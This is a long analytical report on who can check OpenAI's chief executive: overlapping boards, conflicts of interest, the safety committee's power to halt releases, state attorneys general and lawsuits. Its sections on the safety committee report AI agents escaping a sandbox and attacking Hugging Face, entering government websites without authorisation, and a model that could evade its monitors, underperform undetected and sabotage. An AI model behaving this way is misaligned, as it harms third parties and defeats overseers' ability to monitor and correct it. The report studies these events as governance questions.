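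Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The training may help a conscientious director notice when the two duties diverge, but it will do little for one who has already decided that what is good for the company is good for the mission.

### Altman's outside investments

Transformer reported that Altman took no equity in OpenAI at the restructuring. His financial conflicts come mainly from his stakes in other companies that deal with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which draws on evidence from Musk's lawsuit, values these stakes at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies.

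Altman's stake in Helion Energy, a company developing nuclear fusion, is by far the largest of these investments, at about $1.7 billion. OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from Helion. A large contract could raise the value of Altman's shares, whether or not it was the best deal for OpenAI.

The usual remedy is recusal, in which the person with the conflict stays out of the negotiations and the vote. In Helion's case, other OpenAI executives would negotiate the contract and, if it went to the board, the eight other directors would have to approve it. But those executives still report to Altman and know which result would make him richer. Directors can correct for this by hiring their own advisers or comparing the price with rival offers. Because OpenAI has not published the details of its policy, outsiders cannot check whether it requires any of these steps, and they can't easily judge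 how well recusal has worked in the Helion talks.

Directors who would have to police Altman's conflicts of interest have conflicts of their own. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes. If Altman and D'Angelo had both recused themselves, seven members of the present nine-seat board would have been left to decide. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner. Not For Private Gain noted that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

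The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes and transactions are well documented, but they do not by themselves show that OpenAI paid too much or that any director acted improperly. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

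The directors' ties matter to the question of who can remove Altman, even if every contract was fair. D'Angelo, the only director who has voted to dismiss him, held a stake in the same supplier as Altman did. A director whose business depends on good relations with OpenAI also has something to lose from a fight with its chief executive, but the memorandum allows the board to classify that director as independent.

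### Would the shared directors act?

OpenAI says it puts the same people on both boards to "avoid fragmented governance". One reasonable argument for this is that two boards with different members could give the company conflicting instructions, and a wholly separate Foundation board would know less about the business it was supposed to supervise. The directors in 2023 complained that they couldn't get reliable information from Altman, and directors who sat only on the Foundation's board might get even less.

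But this argument equally supports having only a few shared directors, rather than nine of eleven. A Foundation board with three or four shared members could learn what was happening at the company and still have a majority who had taken no part in the decisions under review. Kolter's right to attend meetings and receive papers is another way to inform Foundation directors without giving them a second loyalty.

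In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI calls its structure the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Outside supporters are more restrained, and most compare the settlement with OpenAI's first proposal. In December 2024, OpenAI planned to give the company's board full control of the business and leave the nonprofit to run charitable programmes in areas like health care and education. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protections than proposals of that kind, though the shared directors still trouble her.

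Several critics agree with her about the comparison. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Zvi, who regards the financial side of the deal as theft from the nonprofit, thought the control terms were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a public benefit corporation. The settlement looks worse compared with the 2023 structure, under which the nonprofit managed the business directly. The nonprofit has since lost that power, except over safety and security.

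Some critics think the remaining power is worth very little. In remarks that Zvi quotes, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of the company's chief executive in November 2023. But three of the four directors who dismissed him are gone, and their successors probably concluded that the attempt nearly destroyed the company.

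The Foundation's stake in OpenAI gives its directors another reason to be cautious about dismissing Altman. Not For Private Gain put the stake's value at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If dismissing him cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on health research or AI safety. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed where caution would serve the public better. Even a director with no personal stake in OpenAI could feel this pressure, because the money would go to charity.

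A stock market listing would probably increase it. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a listing but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Dina had already interpreted the arrival of two bank chiefs on the boards as preparation for public investors.

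Directors who dismissed Altman before a listing might put the whole sale at risk, and after a listing the share price would show investors' reaction within minutes. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights will survive the listing. The memorandum does not guarantee that they will, but the company cannot weaken them without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must notify California before giving it.

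Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that the Foundation's board may become more willing to challenge the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move, since OpenAI made it during an uproar over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Public relations may well be part of the explanation, but Christiano is no less free to vote against Altman.

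*The OpenAI Governance Transition* put the chance that the Foundation would eventually get a truly independent board at more than 50%. A year after the restructuring, the Foundation has two directors who don't sit on the company's board, the minimum that the two states demanded. OpenAI put Vélez and Vince on both boards. If they had joined only the Foundation's, four of its eleven directors would have been separate from the company's board, and those four would have needed only two of the shared directors to join them to replace that board.

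Neither board is publicly known to have overruled Altman since his return in November 2023. The closest case in Not For Private Gain's review involves the safety committee, which twice formally requested delays to model releases. Kolter testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority, so the delays don't show what would happen if Altman objected. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors in order to remove him is also untested.

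## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and it does not need to dismiss Altman or replace any director to do so. But to act in time, it depends heavily on information from the people whose decisions it reviews.

### From advisory panel to veto

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Taylor chaired it and led it with fellow directors D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* lists Altman, five employees who worked for him and only three outside directors as members. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board, with the first set due in 90 days.

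Paul Nakasone joined in June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer. OpenAI still listed Altman as a member when Kolter joined.

That September the board made the committee independent of management. Altman left it, and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. OpenAI said the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman still had a vote on the full board, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what would happen if the board and the committee disagreed.

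The October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general placed the safety committee inside the Foundation and gave it authority of its own. According to Stokel-Walker's summary, the committee can order OpenAI to change its safety procedures, and its powers extend to "halting the release of AI models", including models that pass the company's own safety thresholds.

The last part of the clause matters because management controls the thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets them, and Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on changes to it. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Without that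 part of the clause, management could remove the committee's grounds for objecting by relaxing a threshold.

The clause also lets the committee halt a release without proving that anyone broke a rule. But the committee would then have to defend the halt on its own judgment, and the chief executive could point out that the model had passed every agreed test.

If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all still serve, the committee has had five members since Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, and three votes are a majority. Kolter and Christiano, the only Foundation directors without a vote on the company's board, would then need one of the other three for a majority. Dismissing Altman through the company's board takes five votes. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, and Altman has one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board.

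### How OpenAI decides on a release

The *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It applies to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

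OpenAI's staff first test what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, then reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose better ones. Altman or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. The group cannot "filibuster" a release by refusing to make a recommendation, because the framework lets management decide without the group.

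Altman or his delegate then decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk. The committee can review the decision and demand reports from management. Under the 2025 text, the board could reverse a decision. The memorandum, signed six months later, lets the committee itself halt a release.

| Who acts | Who chose them | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Altman or his delegate | Recommends |
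| Altman or his delegate | The company's board appoints the chief executive | Decides, and accepts the remaining risk |
| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, under the usual practice | Reviews, demands reports, can halt |

Under the framework, OpenAI can release a model without the committee's approval unless the committee objects. To stop a release, the members have to notice a problem, agree about it and act, possibly within days. If OpenAI needed their consent, they could stop a release by withholding it, and management would have to persuade them.

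OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to Astra, a new model close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The changes since then seem to have added earlier checks on models without altering who decides on their release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper described its guidelines as early and said that a framework to codify them was still in progress. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model had to pass one review before moving from research to use by staff and another before release.

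OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new *Preparedness Framework* among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 19 November Stokel-Walker still described the same process, in which the advisory group recommends, Altman or his delegate decides, and the committee can intervene. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, exists mainly to satisfy Californian and European law. It requires OpenAI to document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, and it leaves the *Preparedness Framework* in use.

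### The pauses and delays of 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, no one at OpenAI noticed the agents leave their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Over the next ten weeks OpenAI paused training twice and delayed two models, so this is the best period to examine for signs that the committee acted.

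OpenAI announced the first delay on 7 August. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, so it expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August the company disclosed that it had also stopped some training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause carried a commercial risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

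OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

A cautious committee could have found reasons to object. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it should halt development of a Critical model until it had specified matching safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Path to Astra* describes the new safeguards at length, but neither it nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions an updated framework.

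The test results were mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of the time when OpenAI tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, Astra was harder to monitor. It was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes get away with sabotage.

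OpenAI decided that the improvements outweighed the loss of monitorability, and it may well have been right. But the decision was close enough that outsiders would want to know whether the committee had examined it, and neither post mentions the committee.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and followed a research model gaining limited access to the internet. OpenAI had also disclosed other cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. During the pause, the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become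 more persistent at finishing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

This is the clearest public case of OpenAI stopping a release for safety reasons, but nobody appears to have overruled Altman, who had already joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Beaumont's report credits the researchers and the company, and does not mention the committee.

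Under the framework, Altman or his delegate makes decisions like these, but the published accounts do not name the person who ordered either pause or say when the committee learned of the incidents behind them. OpenAI's account of the August pause uses "we" throughout. Management may have acted alone and told the committee afterwards, or the committee may have insisted in private. The committee is not publicly known to have acted against management in any of these cases. According to Kolter, management did not resist the committee's two known requests for a delay, so the power to halt a release has been useful but has not been tested against management's opposition.

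The incidents also expose a gap in the committee's power. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test, and the September pause followed a problem with a research model, so there was no release to halt in either case. The committee's authority over safety procedures presumably extends to training, since the OpenAI Foundation describes its remit as safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". But Stokel-Walker describes the explicit right to halt as applying to releases. If the committee ordered OpenAI to stop a training run and Altman refused, he could at least argue that the memorandum did not give it that power.

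OpenAI has since made it easier in practice to stop a job. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system will help anyone who has the authority to give that order and knows of a reason to give it.

### What the committee gets to know

When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said that company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. The members can also demand reports, but they need to know what to ask for. Altman or his delegate chooses the advisory group, decides what to do with its advice and leads the management that briefs the committee. Kolter also has the right to attend the company's board meetings, but there he mostly sees what management has chosen to bring to the directors. D'Angelo experienced the same reliance on management for information when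 he served on the 2023 board.

Management could give the committee the wrong impression without lying. *Path to Astra* called Astra OpenAI's most aligned model to date, and the *Safety overview* said that models of its class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. Both statements were consistent with the company's tests. A member who heard only the first would have little reason to delay the release, while one who heard both might want to see the underlying results and have somebody independent explain them.

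That kind of checking takes staff. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the committee proper staff and resources, and that the committee "technically exists on paper". It also cites Not For Private Gain's doubts, from November 2025, about what a handful of part-time directors could do. These are campaigners' judgments, and the committee may have more help than outsiders can see. But five people with other jobs could not have checked the evidence on Astra in the two days between *Path to Astra* and the release, so they had either been following the model for weeks or relied on what management told them.

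The campaigners also count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, most recently the Preparedness team, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work, because the company can move the people elsewhere, and OpenAI still has a head of safety systems. But dissolving a team makes it harder for a director to find the person responsible for a particular risk and question them without going through Altman.

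The framework lets employees report suspected violations and request a summary of the advisory group's findings, with limits for highly sensitive information. Under the framework, OpenAI investigates those reports itself, with no guarantee that they will reach the committee.

### Christiano's seat

The Foundation announced on 9 September 2026, six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. Christiano knows enough about AI safety to be hard to mislead. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

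Christiano said he joined because the danger had become urgent. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, stressing that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He argued that AI systems might soon automate AI research completely, perhaps in several months or several years, and that progress could then accelerate very quickly. He also said developers were training agents to maximize reward, which might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents showed that this was more than a theoretical possibility.

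He thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that slowing development was one step a company could take on its own. This suggests he would be willing to vote for a halt. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took these issues, so he did not join expecting a fight. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify. By that standard, the committee's part in the 2026 pauses counts for very little, because outsiders can't see it.

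Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can argue against a launch there but cannot vote to forbid it. He can vote to stop a model only as a member of the committee, where he needs at least two colleagues to agree with him if it has five members. The Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he will receive the same papers as Kolter, whose access the memorandum guarantees.

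Christiano still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, but in that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal is sensible, since he would otherwise be helping the government assess a company he helps govern. But it also means he probably won't learn through his government work what its testers find in OpenAI's models.

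### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A month after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI fired three of the people who might have told the committee things that management had left out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company announced the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 9 October. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

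The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

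OpenAI has real secrets to protect. During testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and a careless message about one could help an attacker. An employee can have good motives and still break a reasonable rule. But an outside evaluator is of little use if the staff who know most about a model are afraid to talk to it. Which account is right depends on what the researchers sent to METR and what they had permission to send, and that is not clear from the public statements.

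The effect on the committee depends less on who is right than on what the remaining staff believe, and they can't easily judge the investigation either. Some will keep quiet if they conclude that raising an awkward finding in the wrong way could get them fired, even if OpenAI fired the three for the reason it gave. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers spoke up.

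Staff who report a concern to the committee, unlike those who go to METR, need not take any secret outside OpenAI, because the committee's members are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. Kolter and Christiano could invite staff to come to them directly and ask management to promise in writing that nobody will be punished for doing so. They could also request the file on the three dismissals under the committee's right to demand reports.

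## Attorneys general and courts as checks on OpenAI

Inside OpenAI, only directors of the Foundation or of the company it controls can remove or overrule Altman. If the Foundation's directors neglected its mission, two elected officials could take them to court: Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated. Neither can dismiss a chief executive, but in 2025 they helped stop a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

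### Why OpenAI has a public overseer

Shareholders can vote or sue if a company's directors misuse its money. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't do either, so US states make their attorneys general responsible for protecting them. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of every nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice has described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects their assets. The opening clauses of the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) extend this supervision to nonprofits from other states that do business in California, including OpenAI's.

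Either official could ask a court to block a transaction or to make directors restore money the charity had lost. The most drastic remedy is to remove a director, which California's Corporations Code lets the attorney general ask a court to do for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. But that provision was written for charities incorporated in California, and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so Bonta would probably have to argue first about which state's law applies.

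In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders sent Bonta a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), asking him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. They argued that the internal affairs doctrine, under which the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal matters, did not apply to the case. In its reply to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) referred to the doctrine's "purported" inapplicability and insisted that it had met all its legal obligations. Jennings would avoid this dispute because the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public under Delaware law.

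A court could remove Altman and several other directors from the Foundation's board, but that would not by itself end his job as chief executive. The remaining directors would normally choose the replacements.

### How the restructuring changed

Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* described OpenAI's December 2024 plan as a deal in which the company would give the nonprofit a large block of shares in exchange for freedom from its control. The board that had fired Altman a year earlier would have lost the power to fire him again.

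Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, when news of a possible conversion came out. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the proposal, and worked with Bonta's office. In May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Jennings's department attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has an obvious interest in claiming credit, and OpenAI faced other pressure, including Musk's lawsuit and a coalition of California nonprofits. But the attorneys general had a lot of leverage. As Axios reported, tens of billions of dollars in recent funding depended on a restructuring, and a round led by SoftBank required OpenAI to finish it by the end of 2025. By going to court, either attorney general might have delayed the restructuring past that deadline, even without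 winning.

The negotiations then lasted almost six months. Bonta's office signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced her statement of no objection the next day. The Foundation kept the right to choose the company's directors, and the safety committee stayed at the nonprofit. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta also listed OpenAI's commitment to remain in California among the concessions he had won.

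Some nonprofit leaders wanted OpenAI's charity to be more clearly separated from its business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) compares the settlement with the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in California into for-profit companies in the 1990s. Those conversions created charities such as the California Endowment, which have their own boards and no ties to the insurers' management. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said that OpenAI's charity and business are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

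The comparison is a fair criticism of the Foundation's independence, but it is a less attractive model for restraining a chief executive, because a charity that separates from a business also gives up its say in who runs it. The December 2024 plan would have separated them in roughly this way. Bonta and Jennings preserved the Foundation's power over the company but did not secure a board likely to use it against Altman.

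### What the attorneys general can enforce

The memorandum gives California's attorney general a continuing role:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Meetings | Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee are available twice a year, and senior company managers every quarter or more often if needed |
| Advance notice | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, a material weakening of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California |
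| Information | Timely information about operations for the meetings, and all material facts about any change that requires notice |
| Outside experts | The attorney general can hire them to review those changes, and the Foundation pays reasonable costs |
| Disputes | The San Francisco Superior Court decides them |
| Duration | No end date; both sides must agree in writing to terminate |

An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI can't start the 21 days with a vague letter. The attorney general has no veto, but he has those three weeks to persuade the Foundation or find a legal ground for asking a judge to intervene. The memorandum sets no fines or other penalties, so if OpenAI broke a term, the court would have to decide what to order.

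Bonta kept all his other legal powers. His promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that the promise no longer held. Judges would probably be reluctant to undo the whole restructuring after investors had relied on it, so a narrower order seems more likely.

Delaware's published conditions include advance notice of significant governance changes. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the meetings and the 21 days' notice apply to both states, and both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

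None of this covers the choice of chief executive. The Foundation's directors could replace the company's board, or the company's board could dismiss Altman, without giving California 21 days' notice. They could also keep Altman after serious misconduct without having to explain the decision to Bonta, unless Bonta raised it at one of the regular meetings.

### The first year of enforcement

By early December 2026, neither attorney general was publicly known to have gone to court to enforce the restructuring terms. The meetings may have taken place and may have influenced OpenAI, but they are private.

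In May 2026 the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI urged Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, the supplier in which Altman and two colleagues held stakes, and to compel OpenAI to hand over documents about conflicts of interest. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition also wanted to know whether OpenAI had withheld details of the contract from his office. If OpenAI was negotiating the contract before it signed the memorandum and did not tell Bonta, he might have grounds to challenge the information he relied on.

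The *OpenAI Report Card*, the campaigners' first-year assessment, criticises the board appointments and accuses OpenAI of quietly removing references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Such a change may be a bad sign, but it is not clearly a breach of the memorandum, which protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and lets OpenAI describe its mission differently elsewhere.

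Bonta's strongest action so far is a lawsuit under laws that apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. His office opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in the San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not name Altman as a defendant.

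Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes both sides.

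If Bonta's account is right, he did not get the information he needed about the year's most serious incidents, even though the memorandum promised timely information. He had to press for it with subpoenas and then a lawsuit.

The suit could still become a significant check on Altman. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the risky activities. The order would overrule management on how it trains and tests models, where the safety committee's authority is less certain than it is over releases. The case is only weeks old, and no judge has decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

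### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, went further than either attorney general by asking a court to remove Altman. He had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of misusing his donations and breaking their promises to build a commercial business and enrich themselves. His lawyer told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity", according to Michigan Public's *As trial against OpenAI begins, Elon Musk seeks Sam Altman's ouster* (2026).

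Musk set out the request in a filing on 7 April 2026, three weeks before the trial. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026) reported that he wanted the court to undo the restructuring and make OpenAI a nonprofit research organisation again. He also asked it to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the business. His lawyers called removal a recognised remedy when a charity's leaders fail its mission, People Matters noted. OpenAI objected that the last-minute change raised many new issues, according to Perlman's *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* (2026).

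The court never ruled on those issues. After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May and unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

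Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that if Musk had sued in time, the jurors and then the judge would have had to decide whether OpenAI's founders misappropriated his donations and broke their promises. The dismissal leaves open whether Altman honoured the charity's mission. It also leaves open whether a judge who found that he had betrayed it would have removed him as chief executive, which would have been an extraordinary step at a company of this size.

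Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS. DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. Appeals courts usually defer to such findings. As of early December 2026, no appeals court is publicly known to have ruled.

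This route counts as tested because Altman opposed the attempt to remove him through the courts and it failed. But the donor who sued lost because he had waited too long, so the case reveals little about how a timely one would end, particularly one brought by an attorney general.

### What these checks can do about Altman

Three of the lawsuits against OpenAI seek very different things from its chief executive:

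| Plaintiff | Filed | What the plaintiff wants concerning Altman | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2024 | Removal as chief executive and as a Foundation director | Dismissed in May 2026 as too late |
| Florida's attorney general | June 2026 | Personal liability under consumer protection law | No reported ruling |
| California's attorney general | November 2026 | Nothing from him personally; an order restricting OpenAI's activities | No reported ruling |

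A state can pursue Altman himself without using charity law, as Florida's case shows. Its Attorney General accuses him of reckless and wilful conduct that harmed residents through ChatGPT. If the state won, he might have to pay, but he could still keep running OpenAI.

An attorney general has a clear advantage over OpenAI's directors because one official can decide to sue and answers to a state's voters. The directors need several votes to act and may have business ties to the company. But politics can also favour OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the company brings California thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. An attorney general might hesitate to drive that away, though Bonta still sued about a year after signing the memorandum.

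The courts are too slow to stop a model release unless a judge grants an emergency order. Jennings's review took more than a year, and Musk's case took about two.

Bonta and Jennings had the most influence when OpenAI wanted to close a deal by a deadline and feared they would object. They may not get a similar opportunity soon, since a stock market listing would not by itself require advance notice under the memorandum. The attorneys general can make it harder for Altman to escape the Foundation's control, but they can't make the Foundation's directors use that control well unless the directors' neglect is bad enough to prove in court.

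Neither Anthropic nor Alphabet has a comparable overseer, because no charity controls either company and being a public benefit corporation does not make Anthropic a charity. An attorney general therefore has no charitable mission to enforce against their directors. Both companies must still obey ordinary consumer and safety laws, and Bonta said in September 2026 that his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

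## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its record

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's closest equivalent to the OpenAI Foundation. It is a group of up to five outsiders who elect, and can remove, four of the company's seven directors. Since 2023 the Trust has appointed four directors, one of whom has resigned. Only one of its five original trustees remains. The Trust is not publicly known to have opposed Dario Amodei on anything.

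### The design of 2023

Anthropic's founders wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the company's first investment documents in 2021, but it was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, they reworked the legal structure with outside lawyers, and Anthropic published an outline of the resulting Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023.

Public benefit status let Anthropic's directors weigh the public's interests, but only shareholders could still elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to people with no financial stake in the company, so it issued all of its Class T stock to the Trust, whose trustees hold no equity.

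Legally, the Trust is a "purpose trust", which has no particular beneficiaries and exists to pursue a goal, in this case the public benefit named in Anthropic's charter.

The Trust gained its power to elect Anthropic's directors in stages. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, it would elect one member of what was then a five-seat board, then two, then three. Each step depended on the passage of time or on how much money Anthropic had raised. Under the charter, the last step would come eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, and no later than May 2027. Anthropic raised the money before that deadline, and Time, which had seen the incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that the Trust would gain its second seat that July and its third in November.

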